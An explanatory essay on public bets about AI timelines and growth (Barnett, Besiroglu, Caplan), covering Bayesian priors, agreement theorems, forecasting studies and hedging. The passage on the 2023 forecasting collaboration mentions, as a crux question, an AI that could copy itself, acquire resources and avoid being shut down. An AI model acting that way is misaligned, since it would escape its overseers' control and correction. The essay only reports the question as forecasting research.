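In April 2022, the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a public bet about AI progress that they could have judged much better by reading public documents. A writer on the internet forum LessWrong had just argued that AI had a greater than 30 percent chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

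Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and predicted that AI would reach at most one of them. Anyone who disagreed could bet at 1:1 odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or risk three dollars to win one with a deadline of January 1, 2030.

The table gives the milestones, Barnett's own later view of each prediction, and where things stand in late 2026.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Status in late 2026 |
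|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and random guessing already earns 25% | Average scores are well above 80%; the every-task condition is harder to confirm |
| One training run that uses over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The computing power used in training was doubling every six months; 3.5 more years of that would lose the prediction | No known run is near 10³⁰ operations; the $1 billion condition depends on cost estimates |
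| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Met |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's tests | Very likely met, though developers now seldom report this score |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | An expert he relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in 2025 |
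| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | Probably a sound prediction | No known demonstration meets the criterion |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | He had not worked out how well humans drive | Not established; the criterion requires Tesla to count errors that a human driver prevented |

AI passed 90 percent on MATH and won Olympiad gold before the end of 2025. Those two milestones are enough to decide both bets against Barnett and Besiroglu, regardless of the other milestones.

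Two people took the offer. Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version and staked $1,500 against $500.

When Barnett announced these bets, he put his chance of losing the one for 2030 above 50 percent. He took it because the odds still favored him. Helm-Burger put up three quarters of the total stake, which implied a 75 percent probability that AI would reach at least two milestones, so Barnett needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. If he had put his chance at 40 percent (an invented figure), he and Besiroglu could have expected to gain $300 between them. An onlooker who inferred from the bet that Barnett thought two milestones unlikely by 2030 would have been wrong.

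### What Barnett found in the dataset

In June 2022, Google published results for Minerva, a language model that solved more than half of the MATH problems, up from a previous record of 6.9 percent. In response, Barnett downloaded the dataset and read the problems, which he had not done before making the bet. He had relied on others, including MATH's creators, who described it as a hard collection of high-school competition problems. He had seen only the examples that people picked for their blogs.

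He found that many of the problems only required putting numbers into a formula. Wolfram Alpha, a calculation website, could have solved some of them. He also noticed that the old record of 6.9 percent came from a version of GPT-2, which was already small and dated, so the low score was weak evidence of what the best models could do.

Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even probabilities at the bets' odds of 1:1 and 3:1, so he would have expected no profit from either bet if he had held those estimates in April.

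A commenter then offered Barnett a second bet, in which he could replace MATH with any milestone he was comfortable with that was similar in spirit. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had been carelessness and that he did not want to do the deeper research needed to choose a replacement. This time he acted more like the bettors in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, who turn down a willing opponent when they might be the less informed side.

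In a later retrospective, Barnett reviewed the other milestones and found similar oversights. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, had revealed the flaw in APPS, but he had missed it. Computing power was known to be doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years at that rate would multiply it by 128. For the Olympiad, he had again trusted somebody else's account of how hard the test was. For self-driving, he had wanted a standard close to human performance, but he had not thought through the implications of most people driving well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

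In response to these verdicts, one commenter objected that 80 percent on MMLU was a hard target, because ordinary people scored only about 35 percent and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 45 percent. Barnett still stood by his prediction about the dishwasher.

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid both takers, although he had not strictly lost yet. The bet required more than 80 percent on each of MMLU's 57 tasks. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent, but Barnett doubted that it had exceeded 80 percent on every task. He thought any win would be on a technicality, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023.

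### Limited attention and secret knowledge

Limited attention fits this case better than private information. In April 2022, anyone could have downloaded MATH, read the AlphaCode paper or extended the trend in computing power. Barnett changed his credences substantially after reading a file that had been available to him all along. Nothing in the public exchange suggests that Tomás B. or Helm-Burger had information from inside a company.

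The people betting on fast progress may not have studied the benchmarks much either. Barnett was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. When a reader suggested that people who talked about short timelines might not believe in them, he answered that few had realized how weak some of the benchmarks were, and that this was hard to tell "without digging into the details, which I regrettably did not either".

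Other readers of the same list drew very different conclusions. One who worked with robots predicted that AI would not pass 90 percent on MATH or win Olympiad gold by 2030. Another expected AI to reach all seven milestones by 2024.

Barnett and Besiroglu worked out in detail how to settle the bet. Their criteria specify which companies' cloud prices to compare and which blog post to consult for how long it takes to load a dishwasher. They put much less effort into judging whether AI would reach the milestones.

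For a $500 bet, it may have been sensible not to spend many hours reading test questions. Someone who puts their chance of winning an even $500 bet at 60 percent expects to gain $100, which would not pay a researcher for that much time. But Barnett's credibility was also at stake, and he worried that losing would ruin it.

Limited attention does not fully explain the bet, however. In Aumann's framework, evidence Bob has not read is equivalent to evidence kept secret from him. Either way, when Alice agrees to bet, Bob should ask what she may know that he doesn't. A bettor who has not read the test questions usually knows it, and should consider that the other side may have read them.

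This applies especially to an open offer. Barnett and Besiroglu invited everyone on a large forum to bet against them, so the people who came forward were likely to be those who found the terms most attractive, perhaps because they had looked most closely at the benchmarks. Barnett and Besiroglu could have considered this before posting and either studied the benchmarks or asked for better odds. The small number of takers should have reassured them only slightly, since most readers had probably not looked closely at the benchmarks either.

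Tomás B., the only person to take the even-odds bet, noticed a similar problem. "I should probably account for the fact that I am the only one," Tomás B. wrote in a comment under the offer, "but still I foolishly think I will win." Tomás B. recognized the kind of inference that the no-trade theorem relies on but bet anyway, and winning does not prove that ignoring it was wise.

Barnett's retrospective account of his mistakes warrants some caution because he wrote it after he had already moved toward shorter timelines, and evidence often looks more obvious in hindsight. He also opened the MATH dataset only because Minerva had done well on it, so he encountered the new and old evidence at almost the same time. He attributed most of his change of mind to the easy problems, but said he also updated a little because the model solved some fairly hard ones. The commenter who offered the second bet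 thought he should have updated much more.

Examining the benchmarks did not settle the larger disagreement either. After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim about three to seven years, but he refused. He said his fundamental model had not changed, though over two years he had moved his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. The 2047 figure allowed for possible delays, such as regulation or war, but he also saw a good chance that no major delays would occur and the transformation would come in the 2030s.

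## Different starting beliefs

Barnett changed his forecasts after reading test questions that were already public. But many disagreements about AI timelines continue even when both sides have read the same material, which may be because they had different starting beliefs.

### How different priors survive the same evidence

Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 5 percent is 1:19 and 50 percent is 1:1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A Bayesian multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

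Suppose Carol gives a milestone a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and Dan gives it 50 percent. A new model then passes a hard test, and both think this result is five times as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Carol's odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, or 21 percent, and Dan's rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or 83 percent.

Carol and Dan would now both expect to gain from a bet at any implied probability between 21 and 83 percent. At even odds, with $100 on each side, Carol would expect to gain about $58 by betting against the milestone, and Dan about $67 by betting on it.

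Neither Carol nor Dan has a reason to back out just because the other is willing to bet. Carol knows what evidence Dan has and that he started at 50 percent, so she learns nothing new about AI from his offer.

The test result raised both credences but left them further apart. More results of the same strength would bring them together, if the results are independent of each other.

| Results seen | Carol's credence | Dan's credence | Gap in percentage points |
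|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 21% | 83% | 62 |
| 2 | 57% | 96% | 39 |
| 3 | 87% | 99% | 12 |
| 4 | 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

Dan's odds are 19 times Carol's in every row. Evidence that both interpret the same way cannot change that factor, but the factor makes less difference to their probabilities as both approach certainty.

Different starting beliefs alone explain lasting disagreement only where strong evidence is scarce. Forecasters have plenty of evidence about benchmark scores but much less about how AI will affect a whole economy, because no country has yet had machines that can do most people's jobs.

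### When forecasters disagree about what the evidence means

Carol might instead think that models pass hard tests about equally often whether or not the milestone is near, because developers train them for tests. Her likelihood ratio would be 1, and she would stay at 5 percent while Dan climbed to 99.8 percent. Each new result would move their forecasts further apart, so they would have more to bet about.

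Two researchers at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, knew about the same AI successes and failures but weighed them differently. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett was impressed that AI had succeeded at games, language and mathematics one after another as developers used more computing power. He thought the remaining gaps, such as acting independently over long periods, might close the same way. His median estimate was that the economy would start growing by more than 5 percent a year in 10 to 15 years. Erdil gave more weight to the simple, everyday tasks that the same models failed, and he expected common sense and independent action to lag well behind.

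An older result in statistics suggests that enough data would settle such a dispute, but it assumes that people know how the data relate to the question. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) drops that assumption.

In their model, the world is in one of two states, and two people watch an endless series of two-valued signals. Suppose the states are "milestone near" and "milestone far", and each month brings either good or bad news about AI. After enough months, both people know how often good news arrives. If both also knew that good news comes in 70 percent of months when the milestone is near and 40 percent when it is far, they would soon agree.

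But suppose they are unsure of those percentages. They see good news in 70 percent of months, and they can never observe how often it would have come in the other state. Dan may have thought beforehand that a rate of 70 percent was three times as likely if the milestone was near, while Carol thought it equally likely either way. Dan's odds then triple from 1:1 to 3:1, which puts him at 75 percent, and Carol stays at 5 percent. Another thousand months would change neither credence, because they can learn only the long-run rate of good news from the signals, and they already know it.

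Carol and Dan could end up with different credences in the milestone even if they had started with the same one. If both had started at 50 percent, Dan would still end at 75 percent and Carol at 50 percent.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also proved that very slight doubt about the signals can leave people in large disagreement, depending on how they distribute that doubt. Their final credences stay close together if they treat rates far from their expectation as almost impossible, as in a bell curve, but can differ widely if they give those rates more probability.

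The theorem covers only indirect evidence, such as benchmark results. Moll and MacAskill may read those results differently, but both will see whether explosive growth has happened when the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033.

### Whether rational people can have different priors

John Harsanyi, who developed the theory of games in which players have different information, held in the late 1960s that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann relied on it for his agreement theorem and defended it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), arguing that two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for disagreeing. If Carol and Dan were such a pair, Dan could not name anything he knows that makes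 50 percent a better starting point than 5 percent.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris rejected the idea that rational people must start with the same probabilities, known as a common prior. The standard theory of rational choice requires a person's choices to be consistent, and a theorist can infer both tastes and probabilities from those choices. Economists accept that rational people can have different tastes, and Morris saw nothing in the theory that rules out different probabilities.

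A defender of the common prior can answer that people learn from shared experience, so their priors should have converged by now. Morris thought this argument worked only in some settings. It is plausible for rainfall, which people observe repeatedly, but weak for the arrival of transformative AI, which can happen only once.

Another defense, a practical one, is that theorists can explain any behavior after the fact if they may give people any priors they like. Morris replied that models with different priors can still rule things out. But the worry also applies to public bets, since anyone can attribute a bet to different priors. That explanation is weak unless the bettors stated those priors before the bet or revealed them in some other way.

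Faruk Gul (1998) raised a more basic objection to Aumann. He argued that there was never a time when everyone held the common prior. People have always had different information, so it is unclear what a claim about their shared starting point describes. Work by Dov Samet and others in the late 1990s offers an answer, at least when the number of possible states is finite. People's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit. By that test, if Moll and MacAskill care only about expected money and each fully understands the other's position, their bet proves that they have no common prior.

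In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asked what people with different priors must believe about where those priors came from. His example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. Hanson showed that neither astronomer can believe that, regardless of the universe's size, nature was equally likely to have switched their priors.

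The same reasoning applies to Carol and Dan. Suppose a coin toss at birth made one of them cautious about new technology and the other enthusiastic. The toss had nothing to do with when AI will reach the milestone, so learning how the coin landed should not change anyone's credence. Once Dan accepts that his 50 percent came from the coin, he has no reason to prefer it to Carol's 5 percent. To keep it, he must believe that the source of his prior was sensitive to the truth about AI in a way that the source of hers was not.

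Many forecasters would readily say that their own background gives them better starting beliefs than their opponents have. An economist may think that studying two centuries of growth produces better instincts about the economy than working at an AI company does, and an engineer may think the reverse. Hanson's theorem allows them to disagree, but their argument then becomes one about whose background is the better guide, and track records can provide evidence about that.

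A critic could also raise Gul's complaint against Hanson's argument, because it requires people to assign probabilities to having had different priors, as if from a standpoint before they had any. The argument also leaves open what people should do when they discover that their prior fails the test. Dan may realize that his optimism came from a coin toss and still not know whether to move to 5 percent, to some number in between, or to something else.

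### The exam bet between Caplan and Barnett

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, made a bet on AI after publicly explaining the basis for his prior. He had given ChatGPT the midterm from his labor economics course to test a colleague's claim that AI could beat most of their students, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D.

Caplan and Barnett drew opposite conclusions from that score. Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan said the result strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts were cherry-picking AI's best work. The reaction surprised Barnett, who saw a D as a sign of rapid progress because programs could barely make sense of simple sentences ten years earlier. Scott Aaronson sided with Barnett and compared Caplan's attitude to dismissing a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten.

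Caplan's prior came from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a group of similar cases. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as it seems while one is thinking about it.

Caplan and Barnett agreed on the following terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as if it were a student.
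- Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500.
- Barnett paid his $500 in advance. The two had already adjusted the terms for the inflation they expected.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four, the bet is off.

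Leaving aside the early payment, the stakes are equal, so the implied probability is 50 percent. Caplan later wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B about three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam in 2029 were an independent coin toss between A and B, the chance of at least five A's in six would be 7 in 64, or 11 percent. One AI sits all six exams, so the results would probably be correlated, which would make five or more A's somewhat more likely. Even so, the bet looked very favorable to Caplan.

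GPT-4 came out in March. Barnett gave it the same exam, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and gave it 66 points, above the 60 needed for an A. Then a reader, Collin Gray, ran the exam again for Caplan, who graded it himself. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 73, which would have been the fourth highest in the class.

Caplan first suspected that the answers he had posted online were in GPT-4's training data, but friends assured him that they were not. He then gave the model the midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan concluded in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

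After the first A, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He refused to concede because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. If he had earlier given himself the 89 percent chance that his forecast of mixed grades suggests, three months of public results nearly reversed his odds of winning, from about 8:1 to about 1:7. A Bayesian would make that change only for evidence more than 50 times likelier if Barnett was going to win than if Caplan was. A forecaster who starts with a strong prior can therefore still change his mind.

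The bet remains open until January 2029 unless Caplan concedes first. By mid-2023, he thought Barnett was likely to beat him, and in early 2025 a listing on the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put Caplan's chance at 7 percent. AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so his chance of winning now depends mainly on the details of the exams and how they are graded.

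Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a page on a forecasting website, credited Caplan with more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades and no defeats, so a loss would be his first. A habit of betting on base rates would produce a record like this, since such bets win whenever things go as they usually do. One reader of Caplan's original post pointed out that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

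A base rate also depends on which cases count as similar. Caplan compared AI with other heavily promoted technologies, while Barnett compared the AI of 2023 with the AI of 2013. Shared evidence about past technologies does not settle which comparison is better, so the choice acts like a prior.

A few months after GPT-4's first A, Caplan bet Barnett that world output would not jump by 30 percent in any year before 2043. The bet was consistent with admitting that he had been wrong about exams. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had thought explosive growth impossible without very capable AI and only 1 percent likely with it. Raising his probability of very capable AI from 10 to 90 percent would raise his probability of explosive growth from 0.1 to 0.9 percent. The evidence from the exams would have greatly changed his view of AI but left the growth bet almost as attractive as before.

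Bet On It reports that he doubts growth because he sees hundreds of bottlenecks between a great technology and a transformed economy. He considers the political ones the hardest. Builders can wait a decade for permits, and regulation has held back nuclear power for generations. He also argues that no AI could ever be persuasive enough to talk regulators out of their rules. One reader replied that AI would not have to persuade every government, because countries that refused to adopt it could lose out to countries that did.

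Caplan asked how world output could more than double in a year, but the bet requires a rise of only 30 percent. He also relied again on Kahneman's maxim, which had just misled him about the exams. His general view has stayed the same since. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, from April 2026, he still scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction.

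### What happened when researchers pressed forecasters to agree

Caplan changed his mind because of an exam result. Researchers have tested whether opposed forecasters can change each other's minds by argument. Asterisk's August 2026 article relies on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and 2023 follow-up study.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. The tournament recruited specialists in AI and in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, although Asterisk describes all 80 experts as AI experts.

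The superforecasters' median odds of growth above 15 percent in at least one year before 2100 fell from 1:19 to 1:39, while the AI experts' stayed at 1:3. The experts' odds were about 6 times the superforecasters' at the start and 13 times at the end.

If the two groups had differed only in their priors, and had received the same evidence from the discussion and interpreted it the same way, that factor would have stayed the same. It doubled, which suggests that they disagreed about what the arguments showed. The superforecasters may instead have heard objections to explosive growth that the experts had already taken into account. Group medians can also hide individual changes that cancel out, so the figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

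*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second study, which had 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100.

| Study and question | Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
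| 2022 tournament: growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2022 tournament: growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | AI experts | 25% | 25% |
| 2023 collaboration: AI catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 2023 collaboration: AI catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The two sides in the second study moved slightly toward each other, but the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 150 times the skeptics'. Most people in both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow, and the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly.

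Rosenberg and his co-authors also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. By these estimates, even the best questions would close only a small part of the gap, so several more years of shared evidence would probably leave the groups far apart.

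Neither study tested how people respond when money depends on being right. Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 for decades, so the organizers rewarded other things, such as clear explanations. The second study also recruited people because they disagreed, and 22 participants are too few to represent everyone who follows AI.

The Asterisk article attributes the failure to converge to weak arguments and different starting beliefs. Its author, a skeptic about explosive growth, debated the subject in the magazine in 2023. He is presumably Matt Clancy, since the contents page of that issue, Asterisk's *AI*, lists the debaters as Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu. He reports that both sides still make the same arguments three years later. Besiroglu, who had joined Barnett in betting against rapid AI progress in 2022, was still discussing the divide in October 2025, at a Stanford seminar described in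 Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

The article uses "starting beliefs" to mean beliefs formed from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. An economist may have watched many promising inventions barely affect the growth statistics, and an engineer may have seen many supposedly impossible problems solved. These beliefs act as priors when the two read a new paper about AI, but Aumann would count them as information. Two people who had a common prior at birth and then lived different lives should still treat each other's views as a summary of the other's experience, and should move toward each other even if neither can list the evidence. The experiments found little such movement. So different experience explains the disagreement only if each side also thinks that its own experience is more relevant or that the other side has misread its own.

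### The arguments over growth

Economists' and technologists' forecasts of AI-driven growth are extremely far apart. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about a 60 percent chance to a period of AI-driven progress with growth well above 10 percent a year, and perhaps above 100 percent.

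Textbook economics contains a simple case for such growth. Output depends on workers and on capital, such as machines and buildings. If the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are fewer people to run it. If machines can do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears and output can rise in proportion to capital. Let each dollar of capital produce *A* dollars of output a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

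*g* = *sA* − *d*

Suppose people reinvest 25 percent of output each year, and 5 percent of capital wears out. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, growth is about 3 percent. If it produces a full dollar, because computers and robots do valuable work without human help, growth is 20 percent.

Barnett adds that developers can copy software cheaply, so the number of AI workers can grow much faster than the number of people. Those workers could also do research that improves the next generation of AI, which would raise *A*. He expects this to continue until physical limits stop it, by which point growth may be very fast.

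Moll and Imas accept much of this. They agree that standard theory does not rule out double-digit growth, and they say that an ordinary undergraduate model can produce it with innocent-looking assumptions. Their objection is that the assumptions must all hold at once within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, and less on things that still need human beings or scarce materials.
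3. Customers can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be before estimating a growth rate. Someone who expects Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would forecast lower growth if asked how rich Americans will be, and they consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

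The idea of weak links explains how very capable AI could produce such modest numbers. In a simple model, the economy consists of many tasks that take equal amounts of labor, and a finished product needs all of them. If AI performs half the tasks instantly and for free, the workers can move to the other half, and output doubles. If AI performs 90 percent of them, output rises tenfold. Spread over 15 years, these gains match the two growth rates in the previous paragraph. Growth above 15 percent for that long would therefore require AI to take over about 90 percent of the tasks, however well it performed the first half.

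The economist Charles Jones reasons this way in a 2026 article, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and to keep improving very quickly, but he thinks it will add only modestly to growth for the next decade or two. A related paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti fits a model of weak links to data on several decades of automation.

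Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the paper for basing its forecast on past automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks one at a time, and technologists expect AI to break this pattern. A model fitted to those decades will still predict slow progress through the remaining tasks. But economists can fairly ask what data they should use instead, since nobody has observed an economy with AI that can do almost everything.

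Jones and Tonetti's paper is unlikely to persuade either side. In its simulations, according to Asterisk, growth goes past 20 percent under some assumptions and stays near its usual rate under others. Readers who disagree about which assumptions are more realistic can therefore accept every equation and still keep their credences in explosive growth.

Moll and Imas's list has a similar limitation. If someone gives each of the five assumptions a 60 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 8 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. At about 72 percent each, it is 20 percent, which is the probability implied by the August 2026 growth bet. Two people could therefore take opposite sides of that bet even if they differ only moderately on each assumption.

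The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent. An AI good enough to automate research might also automate the rest of the economy sooner, find substitutes for scarce materials and defend against cyberattacks. If one breakthrough could make several assumptions true together, multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of explosive growth. Moll and Imas could answer that some obstacles have little to do with how capable AI is. People may prefer a human nurse, for example, and keep paying for one.

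Moll and Imas also think that opponents close to AI may extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, and that others may be reasoning toward a conclusion they like or be drawn to the mathematics of growth models. Coey similarly attributes economists' caution to their habit of extrapolating from past automation. Each side doubts how the other formed its priors, as Hanson's theorem requires of people who disagree in this way. A good record at predicting what AI can do would not settle this dispute, because Moll and Imas already agree with the technologists that an explosion in capabilities is under way.

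## Risk, hedging and the value of money in an AI boom

Two people who agree about the chance of explosive growth may still want to bet on it, because extra money in a boom could be worth more to one than to the other. For example, someone who expects AI to take their job might badly need a few thousand dollars that would be of little use to someone who expects AI to make them rich.

Economists call the worth of one more dollar the marginal utility of money. It normally falls as a person gets richer, but the break-even formula for a bet treats a dollar as equally valuable however the bet ends.

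### The break-even credence when a boom dollar is worth less

Consider a bet at 4:1, in which the yes side wins $4 if explosive growth arrives and loses $1 if it doesn't. A yes bettor with credence *p* should accept if

4 × *p* × (value of a dollar in a boom) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (value of a dollar otherwise)

The break-even credence depends only on the ratio of a dollar's value in a boom to its value otherwise. If that ratio is *m*, the break-even credence is 1 / (1 + 4*m*).

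| Value of a boom dollar compared with a dollar otherwise | Break-even credence at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |

The no side uses the same formula with its own *m*, and accepts if its credence is below the result. Suppose a skeptic who values a boom dollar at half gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance, and bets $2,000 against $500 that it won't happen. The skeptic expects to lose $250. But they would lose the $2,000 only in a boom, when it would hurt as much as losing $1,000 in ordinary times. If the loss is counted as $1,000, the skeptic expects to gain $50. The bet is a hedge because it pays if the boom doesn't come, when the skeptic would otherwise be worse off. An onlooker who inferred from these odds that the skeptic's credence was below 20 percent would be wrong.

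The richer a boom makes a bettor, the less an extra dollar is worth to them. Economists often assume that this value is proportional to 1/*c*^γ, where *c* is the bettor's consumption and γ measures their aversion to risk. If γ is 1, doubling the bettor's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

A single year of 30 percent growth would then raise the break-even credence only from 20 to about 25 percent, or to 30 percent if γ is 2. Ten such years would make people almost 14 times as rich, which would raise the break-even credence to 78 percent even with γ at 1. The correction is therefore much larger for a bet that pays out well into a boom than for one that pays out at the first sign of it.

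### Betting without disagreeing

Suppose Erin owns shares in AI companies, and a dollar in an AI boom is worth half as much to her as a dollar without one. Frank is a translator who expects AI to replace him, and a dollar in a boom is worth twice as much to him as a dollar without one. Both put the chance of a boom at 20 percent. Frank bets $500 that the boom will happen, and Erin bets $2,000 that it won't.

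Neither Frank nor Erin expects to make money from the bet. But each would receive money when they needed it more, so Frank gains $400 on average and Erin gains $200, measured in ordinary-times dollars.

They would both still want the bet if Frank's credence in a boom were 15 percent and Erin's were 25 percent, even though Frank would then be betting on a boom that he considered less likely than Erin did.

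The no-trade theorem doesn't forbid such bets, because Erin and Frank still have risks to share.

Frank's situation could be common. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from a Federal Reserve Board economist's outline, models a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With the paper's γ of 4, an extra dollar would then be worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before, so at 4:1 odds it should bet on the boom at any credence above 7 percent. If the household kept its share in the same boom, its consumption would rise by half and its break-even credence would be 56 percent.

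Households in the model buy shares in AI companies as insurance, which pushes up the price. Even a 1 percent chance of the jump in each period makes the ratio of price to dividends roughly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares. So a high price for AI shares may partly reflect fear of AI, not only optimism about its profits.

### The 2013 argument about bets and portfolios

Caplan thinks scholars should be willing to bet publicly on their views, and his colleague Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". The economics blogger Noah Smith liked the idea but said it doesn't always work. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he described two bets of his own, with stakes measured in pizza dinners.

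Smith bet the economist Brad DeLong one dinner against 50 that US inflation would exceed 5 percent by July 2015. Anyone who knew only about this bet would infer that Smith thought the chance was above about 2 percent. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec 25 dinners against one that inflation would stay below 5 percent. If inflation passed 5 percent, Smith would come out 25 dinners ahead, and if it didn't, he would break even. Since he couldn't lose overall, nobody could infer from the two bets together what he expected.

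Smith argued more broadly that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Even without the second bet, he might have had cash in the bank that inflation would erode, and the bet with DeLong would have protected it. He also admitted to motives unrelated to inflation, such as wanting an excuse to go out for pizza.

He ended by quoting a tweet from Tyler Cowen: "I say portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." According to Econlib (2009), Cowen had earlier called investment portfolios people's "real bets", and Caplan had answered that a portfolio covers only a narrow range of questions, all bundled together.

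Caplan replied more fully in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. He argued that if portfolios revealed beliefs, Cowen and Smith should be able to tell a stranger's beliefs from their investments, and nobody can. Most people also leave their investments alone for years, and Cowen himself changed his mind "a hundred times a day" while following the same simple financial strategy. Caplan attributed this to mental accounting, the habit of treating pots of money as if they were separate. Someone choosing a pension fund may think only briefly about inflation, but will think about little else when betting on it. The best way to learn what someone believes about a question is therefore to press them to bet on it.

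In *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok reached a similar conclusion without assuming that people compartmentalize. He noted that a portfolio could reveal all of someone's beliefs only if trading were free and an asset existed for every possible future. A bet creates an asset that markets don't sell. Smith could offset his inflation bet because he found a second opponent, but Tabarrok's earlier bet with Caplan about how an expert would answer a question was hard to offset.

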